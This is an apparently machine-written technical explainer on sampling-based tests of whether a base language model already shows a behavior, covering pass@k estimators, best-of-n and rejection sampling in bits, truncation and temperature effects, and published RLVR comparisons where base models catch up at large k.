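# Sampling-based tests of whether a behavior already lies within a base model's output distribution

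## What does it mean for a behavior to lie within a base model's output distribution?

A language model assigns probabilities to text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers train language models in stages. To test whether a late stage added a behavior, researchers give the model from before that stage the same prompt many times and look for the behavior in its responses. If the earlier model sometimes declined a dangerous request or solved a hard equation, the later training may only have made an existing behavior more frequent. Current debates about reasoning and safe behavior in AI systems draw on these sampling tests, but the results are hard to interpret without a definition of when a behavior counts as already present in the earlier model.

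### Base models and post-training

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining. Post-training is all the later training that shapes behavior, using example answers, human preferences or rewards.

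Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, continues the prompt as if it were part of a document. It outputs "George W. Bush" and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also gives the right name, but it treats the prompt as a question. It names Bush in a full sentence, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

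With a suitable prompt, a base model can also act as a rough assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model write the assistant's next turn. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. A helpful reply is then a likely continuation of the transcript.

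### The elicitation view

Results like that one suggest that post-training mostly brings out what pretraining has put in. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model. Lambert compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine and then finds much of its speed during the season by improving aerodynamics and other systems. His example is OLMoE, an open model whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 between two releases, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

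An older and stronger version comes from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, whose "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment training teaches the model which format to use with users. Lambert accepts the elicitation part but rejects "superficial", because reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a whole suite of reasoning tests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of program length, estimating the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a target level of performance on a task. Pretrained models can reach strong performance, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduces the required length to less than a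 kilobyte.

The question matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If post-training only selects among outputs that pretraining has made available, then honest or careful behavior depends more on the pretraining text, and developers who want more of it have reason to work on that text. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model can simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, so they favor adding stories of admirable AI systems to the training data. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far this elicitation view holds. The evidence they cite includes a finding consistent with the view, that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data (Guo and colleagues, 2025), and one that conflicts with it, that some small models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch (Donoway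 and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues also expect the view to become less accurate as developers scale up post-training.

They illustrate elicitation with computer code. A base model trained on both good and bad code is capable of writing good code, but it often writes something worse because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Post-training then elicits an ability the model already had. This account depends almost entirely on what "capable" means, and the obvious way to define it precisely is useless.

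### Why a nonzero probability settles nothing

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to a prompt under stated decoding settings (the rules for drawing tokens). In the literal sense, a behavior lies within that distribution if its probability is above zero.

Every behavior that text can express meets this condition. For each token i in the vocabulary the network computes a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

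P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from what precedes it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N₋₁)

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These are all positive, so the distribution contains every finite string, including a courteous refusal, a correct proof, and a page of random punctuation. The same is true of an untrained network with random parameters. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore call strict mathematical support (the set of outputs with probability above zero) too weak for analyzing capabilities. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the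 Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also calls literal support "usually the wrong distinction", since a behavior can have positive probability and still be too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples.

Decoding settings can give a string a probability of exactly zero, but these zeros are no more informative. Many experimenters truncate the distribution by keeping only the most likely tokens at each step, such as those that together hold 90% of the probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) sampled with that cutoff in *LLM Probability Concentration*. Under truncation, any string that needs a discarded token has zero probability, so a researcher can move a string out of the distribution by changing one setting, without changing the model's parameters.

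Sampling also cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a behavior is much rarer than one in n, then n samples will almost always contain no instance of it. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

A falsifiable claim that a behavior lies within a base model's output distribution must specify a rate, a set of prompts, decoding settings and a sample budget (the number of responses drawn per prompt). A hypothetical example is "At temperature 1.0 without truncation, this model refuses at least once in 100 responses on 80% of these 500 requests." Temperature controls how flat or steep the token probabilities are.

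Whether a behavior looks absent can depend on the set of prompts, which is easy to neglect. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings and then tested whether they could chain them. One version of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, solved none of 150 held-out problems in 64 samples each, so the behavior looked absent. Yet reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt success rate to about 48%. A likely explanation, from the training logs, is that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples before reinforcement learning.

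### One string and a whole behavior

A refusal can take any of a vast number of wordings, and the probability of refusing is the sum over all of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the quantity for a prompt x and a behavior B as the probability that a sampled output shows B:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · B(y), summed over all responses y

Here B(y) is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, and p is the per-sample rate. Determining B(y) requires a verifier, which may be an answer key, a phrase list, another model or a person. Jones and colleagues also use the probability of one specific output as a stand-in, which takes only a single pass through the model to compute. They warn that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to produce the behavior in some other wording.

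The two numbers differ because alternative wordings of the same idea split the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. In one of its examples, GPT-3 has to name the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A.", which means the same as "USA", a lower probability than "Canada".

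A base model can be much more likely to refuse than to produce any particular wording of a refusal. Suppose a refusal is 20 tokens long, something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that, because it could put other people in danger," and the base model gives each token a probability of one half, given the tokens before it. That exact sentence then has a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Now suppose that at ten of the 20 positions the other half of the probability goes to an equally good wording ("afraid" for "sorry", "assist" for "help"), and at the remaining ten it goes to text that no longer refuses. The refusal then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely versions, with a combined probability of 1 in 1,024.

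The chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, that is about 0.1% for the exact sentence and about 62% for some version of it. The second figure would be higher if it included refusals that open in other ways.

The probability of one exact response is an even worse guide to how often a behavior occurs when comparing a base model with its post-trained successor. Yang and colleagues found that the effective number of plausible next tokens at the start of a response can fall from about 12 in a base model to about 1.2 in an aligned one. If those values held throughout a 20-token response (they do not, since the number usually drops as a response goes on), a typical response would have a probability of 1/12²⁰, about 3 × 10⁻²², under the base model and 1/1.2²⁰, about 1 in 38, under the aligned model. This difference of a factor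 of 10²⁰ could arise even if both models refused equally often, because the base model spreads its refusals over far more wordings. Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment training mainly steers the model toward stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already has few plausible continuations. In support, they found that giving a base model a short opening of this kind also narrows what follows.

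### Three claims that people run together

The claim that a base model "can already refuse" may mean that a refusal is possible, which is true of every model and every behavior. It may mean that refusals occur often enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Or it may mean that the model refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a process on Linux.

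Two base models could each refuse 5% of dangerous requests, while one also refuses 5% of similar but harmless requests and the other refuses almost none of them. A test that samples only on dangerous requests would give both models the same score, even though they need very different post-training. The first model still has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of request, whereas the second already does and only needs to refuse the dangerous ones more often. Only the second shows what one could call context-appropriate use, which a test can detect only if it also samples on harmless requests.

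Research on reasoning suggests that models can learn how to perform a reasoning step and when to perform it at different stages of training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a counterpart trained to reason at length before answering. For each base model, they found a handful of directions in its internal activity that each bring on a particular kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking. They then had the base model write while using the trained model to determine which direction to apply and when. In the four pairs where the counterpart was trained with reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the two models while steering only about 5 to 12% of tokens. In the four pairs where the counterpart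 had learned from a stronger model's written solutions, it closed about 11%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps that the base model already has. The 76% figure probably overstates what the base model contributes, because they tuned the directions to reproduce the trained model's text, which gives the base model some help with the steps themselves as well as their timing. The experiment also intervenes on the model's internal activity, so it does not show how often the base model would reach the same solutions through unaided sampling.

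### Sharpening and expansion

Post-training may affect a behavior through sharpening or expansion. Sharpening raises the probability of outputs that the base model already produces at a measurable rate. Expansion produces successes that the base model does not reach within the stated sample budget. The definition has to include the budget, as the mathematics of a common training objective shows.

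Many post-training methods maximize a reward R while penalizing distance from the base model. The measure of distance is KL divergence, which grows as one probability distribution moves away from another, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu derive the distribution q that best satisfies this objective, starting from the base distribution p₀:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

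Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the base model by a factor that depends on its reward. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A base model that was right once in 1,000 samples would then be right about 96% of the time after ideal training. If it was right only once in a billion samples, the trained model would be right about once in 45,000, and most experimenters would see no correct answers before or after training.

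The formula makes both cases a reweighting of the base distribution. Because every response has a nonzero probability without truncation, one could describe any change as a reweighting, even the appearance of an ability that nobody could have sampled from the base model in a lifetime. Actual training also falls short of the ideal, since it cannot reward a response that it never samples.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) draw the same number of responses from the base model and the trained model, under matched decoding settings. They count a question as reached if at least one response passes the verifier, so the result depends on how many responses they draw. They classify questions that only the trained model reaches as expansion, those that both models reach as preservation, and those that only the base model reaches as shrinkage. A simple before-and-after score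 would hide the shrinkage. Pass@k, the usual summary statistic in this field, also depends on the number of attempts, k.

Whether a result is labeled expansion or sharpening can depend on the sampling budget, even for the same models. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 samples and its trained successor solves it every time. A lab that draws 100 samples from the base model has a 1% chance of seeing it succeed, and will almost certainly report expansion. A lab that draws 100,000 will almost certainly see a success and report sharpening, and both reports are correct for their budgets. The label also doesn't show how much the training had to do. Qu classifies both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 as amplification, while noting that they pose very different exploration problems for training.

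## How do pass@k, best-of-n and rejection sampling test for a behavior?

To test whether a base model already shows a behavior, an experimenter chooses the prompts, how to present them, the decoding settings, the number of samples and a verifier, and then draws the samples. The experimenter repeats the procedure on the post-trained model for comparison. All of these choices can affect the result, including some that the final graph does not show.

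### The steps of a test

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Both models received the same prompts, taken from standard benchmarks including AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. Experimenters often show a base model a few worked examples first, but Yue and colleagues left these out because they might change how the model reasons. Without them, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but with enough samples they also wrote correct ones.

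Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step (top-p 0.95), and cut off responses at 16,384 tokens. For most benchmarks they drew between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem. They checked final answers against a key, or ran unit tests on code, and plotted the share of problems that each model solved within k attempts.

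If the trained model's curve starts higher but the base model's curve meets it as k grows, that suggests sharpening. If the trained model's curve is still higher at the largest k, that suggests expansion at that budget. In these experiments, the base models' curves eventually passed the trained models' curves.

The prompt can still influence the model without worked examples. One of the templates described the model as a helpful assistant and included an instruction to reason step by step. This would be a bigger concern in a test for refusals, because the description of an assistant may itself cause them. The measured rate applies to the base model with its template, and could be different with the bare question. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, call the per-sample rate "operational" because it changes with the prompt, the decoding settings,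 the length limit, the program that extracts the answer and the scoring rule.

The length limit alone can make a large difference. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released reasoning models with their starting models before reinforcement learning, which all already wrote long chains of reasoning. With a limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the smaller starting models finished only 12 to 65% of their physics solutions, and an unfinished solution scores zero. Yang then selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. On these problems, the starting models scored 44% under that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68%. A test with a short limit would have counted many of these solutions as missing when the model had only run out of tokens.

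### From counts to a curve

For a single prompt with per-sample rate p, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k independent samples:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its prompts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the formula assumes independent samples with a fixed success probability p, so it doesn't apply to methods where the model revises an attempt after seeing feedback.

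An average score gives little information about how successes are spread across problems. A model with a pass@1 of 10% might have a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, or it might solve a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never. Its pass@100 would be above 99.9% in the first case and still 10% in the second.

An experimenter does not know p, only that c of the n samples passed. One could draw exactly k samples and record whether any of them passed, but this gives a 0 or a 1 for each prompt and is very noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew 200 samples per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, with this formula:

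estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-sample groups that contain no success. If one of four samples passed, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is one half.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the first formula instead gives a biased estimate. In this example, that shortcut gives 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44. One of their example tasks, decoding a simple cipher, had a p of about 0.005, which makes the true pass@100 about 39%. Over many repeats of the test with 200 samples each, the shortcut would give 33% on average and the estimator 39%. Since the shortcut understates rare successes, it would tend to make a base model look worse next to its trained successor.

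The estimator only works for k up to n, and claims about larger k need further assumptions about how p varies between prompts. When k equals n, the estimate for each prompt is again either 1 or 0. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the estimate for each prompt is noisiest at the right-hand end, where the comparison between base and trained models matters most.

### What a number of samples can detect

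The same formula gives the chance that a behavior appears at least once in a test. With 256 samples, that chance is 92% if p = 0.01 and 23% if p = 0.001.

| Per-sample rate | 8 samples | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

If none of the n samples shows the behavior, the experimenter can still put an upper limit on p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The limit is about 1.2% for 256 samples and 0.3% for 1,024.

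This limit applies to a single prompt chosen in advance. Among 100 prompts that each had a success rate of 1.2%, about five would show no success in 256 samples. If all 25,600 samples from the 100 prompts failed, the experimenter could conclude that the average rate over these prompts was below about 0.012%, but one prompt could still have a much higher rate.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses such rates to sort prompts. A prompt is easy if p is above 0.6 and reachable if p is between 0.1 and 0.6. It is a boundary prompt if p is below 0.1 but 256 samples still have more than a 40% chance of including a success, which requires a p of at least about 0.002. The remaining prompts are out of reach. Zhou sorts the prompts with one set of base-model samples and measures pass@k with another, because otherwise a prompt that qualified through a lucky success would automatically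 score 1 at k = 256.

The column for eight samples also applies to training. Zhou's reinforcement learning draws groups of eight responses per prompt, and at p = 0.01 about 92% of such groups contain no success to reward. Training may therefore rarely reward a behavior that a test with 256 samples would probably find.

Detection limits also affect problem-by-problem comparisons. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) adopts the classification from *The Invisible Leash* (preservation, shrinkage and expansion) and uses "out of support" for problems that neither model solves. That label is too strong, since a model that solves a problem in 0.5% of samples can easily fail to solve it in 256 samples. Chance also adds to the counts of expansion and shrinkage. Suppose two models each have a 0.27% chance per sample of solving any problem in a set. Each model then has an even chance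 of solving a given problem at least once in 256 samples, so about a quarter of the problems would count as expansion and another quarter as shrinkage, even though the models are equally good at them.

Yang's comparison corrects for luck. It takes the trained model's score on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, and subtracts the starting model's score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. If the two models were equally good, the lucky wins on each side would roughly cancel.

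### Choosing the best of n

Pass@k gives credit if any sample succeeds, but a user who wants one answer needs a way to choose it. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the result of best-of-k with a perfect scorer, one that correctly identifies which samples will pass.

Best-of-n with an imperfect scorer can succeed much less often than pass@k. A version of Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the unit tests on 77.5% of problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%, so the model's own probabilities often failed to identify a correct sample when there was one. Yue and colleagues prefer pass@k to best-of-n because a weak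 scorer may discard the response that shows the behavior.

Best-of-n is still useful as a measure of how much selection a result took. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of optimizing imperfect objectives, uses the KL divergence from the original distribution as the amount of optimization. To derive it for best-of-n, rank all possible responses by score and let u be the share of the base model's samples that score below a given response. If ties are negligible, choosing the best of n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. A response at the very top becomes n times as likely, while one in the middle nearly disappears if n is large. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses is the KL divergence:

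KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 4.5 nats for n = 256 (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before performance on the true objective began to get worse. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scorer prefers 1. As n grows, the selected answer is almost always 1, and the true KL divergence approaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely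 to contain duplicates, which is more plausible for long free text than for one-word answers.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of distance. Swapping the two distributions gives a KL bound of n − 1 − ln n, or about 249 nats for n = 256. This is large because the base model often gives low-scoring responses that best-of-256 almost never returns.

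### Rejection sampling and selection in bits

Rejection sampling replaces the score with a condition. A program draws responses and keeps only those that meet the condition, for example those that refuse. (OpenAI's post also uses the name for best-of-n.) If a behavior has per-sample rate p, it takes 1/p draws on average to get one response that shows it. Every response that passes becomes 1/p times as likely as before, and all others get probability zero. The logarithm of the factor is the same for every surviving response, so the KL divergence is simply:

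KL = ln(1/p) = −ln p

Of all distributions that always show the behavior, this one is closest to the base model. Any other would also change the relative probabilities of the passing responses, which adds to the distance.

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so selecting a behavior with rate p takes log₂(1/p) bits. One bit of selection keeps half of the model's responses, weighted by probability. A behavior that appears in 1% of samples takes 6.6 bits to select, and one that appears in 0.1% takes 10. In the earlier example of a 20-token refusal, selecting the exact sentence would take 20 bits, but selecting a refusal in any of its 1,024 wordings would take 10. OpenAI's 10 nats of reinforcement learning correspond to about 14.4 bits, as much selection as keeping one response in 22,000.

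Less than perfect reliability is cheaper. To raise a behavior from a rate of p to a rate of r, the smallest possible KL divergence is

r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

By this formula, raising the behavior's probability from 1% to 90% takes at least 5.5 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for reaching 100%. The formula also connects best-of-n with pass@k. If the score is only pass or fail, best-of-n shows the behavior with probability pass@n and takes at most log₂(1/p) bits, however many samples are drawn. At p = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the general best-of-n bound is 11.8 bits, but the actual value is 6.6.

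Measuring in bits separates what the base model contributes from what the selection contributes. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct line of reasoning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, getting one particular 20-token sentence from uniform draws would take about 312 bits of selection. In the earlier example, the base model needs only 20 bits for its exact refusal, because it already makes that refusal far more likely than uniform draws would. Whether a behavior is "already there" then becomes a matter of degree, and an experimenter can report the number of bits instead of choosing a cutoff.

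The bits do not measure whether the base model can tell good responses from bad ones. An answer key may select a solution that the model could not recognize as correct, as happened with many of the Codex programs.

Averaging a behavior's rate over prompts can also hide that the behavior is almost absent from some of them. If the rate is 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/32,768 on the others, the behavior needs 1 bit on the first half and 15 on the second, or 8 on average. The average rate is about 1/4, which corresponds to only 2 bits.

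### Scoring a given response

Instead of waiting for a base model to produce a response, a researcher can supply one and compute how likely the model was to write it. Yue and colleagues did this with perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)), summed over the N tokens of the response

A perplexity of 1.2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was about 1/1.2, or 83%. For two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from a base model and 16 from its RLVR-trained version, and scored all of them under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They conclude that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses.

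That conclusion rests on only two problems, and perplexity reflects the average probability per token, not the probability of generating a whole response. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, even if the base model wrote it. The comparison shows that the trained model's text is typical under the base model on average, but it doesn't measure how often the base model would solve the problem.

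The average can also hide a few decisive tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the most likely next token differed between a base model and its trained version at only about 4% of positions. Suppose a response has 990 tokens of probability 0.9 and ten of probability 0.001. Its perplexity is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if every token had probability 0.9, but the ten unlikely tokens alone add about 100 bits of surprisal. If they contain the idea that solves the problem, the base model would practically never produce it, despite the ordinary perplexity.

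The total probability of a response avoids this averaging and can reveal rates far too low for sampling to detect. The probability of any single response that shows the behavior is a lower limit on p, but usually one far too low to be useful, because it covers only one wording. Similarly, Chen and colleagues ran unit tests instead of comparing each program with a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job.

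Unlike likelihood scoring, sampling counts every wording that the verifier recognizes but misses very rare behavior. A strong case that a behavior is present needs successes in samples. Likelihood scores are more useful for finding where a particular response departs from what the base model would write, if the researcher looks at individual tokens as well as the average.

### How temperature and top-p change the result

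Temperature, written T, divides each token's score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. No temperature above zero makes a token impossible, but temperature can drastically change how often a rare behavior appears.

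If a base model's first token decides whether it refuses, it might have a 1% chance of starting a refusal and a 99% chance of complying at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, the refusing token's probability drops to about 0.05%, and the chance of seeing at least one refusal in 256 samples falls from 92% to 11%. With top-p 0.95, that chance is zero at either temperature, because the complying token already holds more than 95% of the probability and the sampler discards everything else. Yue and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 to test reasoning. A search for refusals with those settings could find none, even though the model refuses in 1% of responses at temperature 1 without top-p.

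Top-p can remove surprisingly likely tokens in this way. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is". Top-p 0.95 then keeps only "is" and removes reasonable alternatives such as "was". *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that the set of allowed tokens shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The loss is therefore most severe for behavior that goes against a confident prediction, which is the kind a base model rarely shows.

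Experimenters still have a good reason to truncate: a model gives some probability to tokens that make no sense in context, and over a long response one of them may be sampled and derail the text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation in the true distribution of text, though the threshold necessarily discards some valid tokens too.

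In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured that loss by checking how often human writers' words fall outside the allowed set. Averaged over five open models, top-p 0.95 excluded 3.9% of the tokens people had chosen, and top-p 0.9 excluded 8.0%. If exclusions were independent, only about 45% of human-written 20-token passages would survive at top-p 0.95, but exclusions may cluster, so we can't tell from the token rate alone how many whole passages become unreachable. Garcés Arias and colleagues also warn that a software library's default settings can truncate more than the stated parameter suggests. A test that reports only its temperature may also have used top-p or a similar cutoff.

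Choosing the temperature is harder because the best value depends on the number of samples. For one code model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of a hundred has to be correct but makes a single attempt less likely to be the model's best guess.

The best temperature can also depend on the problem. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) pooled samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.2. Averaged over four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, the pooled samples solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6. The pooled set was about twelve times as large, but in a check on one model and one benchmark, increasing the number of samples at a single temperature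 to 13,312 added only correct answers with invalid reasoning.

The case study is weaker evidence. One model solved a competition problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Zero successes in 1,024 samples is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, which is higher than the 0.2% observed at T = 0.7. The counts alone therefore do not show that the model cannot find the solution at T = 0.9, although none of the failed attempts followed the successful line of reasoning.

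Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied how temperature affects success under repeated sampling. They used four models and three benchmarks, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The success rate on a problem usually had a single peak across temperatures. Harder problems were less likely to share a good temperature, but the overlap shrank only slowly with difficulty. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% at some sample budgets. Tuning the single temperature to the number of samples removed most of that advantage.

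Comparing the base and trained models at one shared temperature may favor either of them. Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above T = 1.0, while the trained model was fairly stable, and chose 0.6 because both did well there. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's at 0.6, which took a temperature of 0.9 on one benchmark. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k, so its narrower output distribution explained only part of the difference.

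## Do base models catch up with trained models when sampled many times?

In most published comparisons on mathematics, base models do catch up. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) greatly improves a model's score on a single attempt, but when both models get hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model usually solves about as many problems as the trained model, and often more.

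### The crossing curves

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who sampled base and trained models with the same settings. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the math-focused Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the trained counterparts came from SimpleRLZoo, a public collection of models trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining and rewarded only for correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to the AIME24 competition.

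With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models improved faster as the number of attempts (k) grew, and they overtook the trained models when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128, or about two dozen of the 272 problems. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started with a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME24, but their base models eventually overtook them too.

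Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in math problems with images. However, developers had already tuned the starting models in those tests to follow instructions or trained them on a stronger model's solutions. The results therefore only show what RLVR adds to a model with some post-training, not to a base model.

The margin by which the base model overtakes the trained model can be small, and it depends on how long training lasts. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other problems from that collection and on the easier MATH500.

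| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With 256 samples per problem, the model trained for 150 steps was less than a point behind the base model on Omni-MATH and a point ahead on MATH500. Models trained with five other algorithms also beat the base model on MATH500, by one to six problems out of 500, and three of the five were slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. The paper's claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong for these runs. The trained model fell clearly behind only after longer training. By step 450, its pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 5.2 points below the base model's, or about 43 problems,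 even though its pass@1 was still rising.

### Which problems the base model solves, and how

Two models with similar totals may solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each one solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model missed. The starting model solved four that the trained model missed.

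A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution for 24 of them, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had a sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. Lucky guesses thus explain few of the base model's successes in this check, but the AIME24 part covers very few problems.

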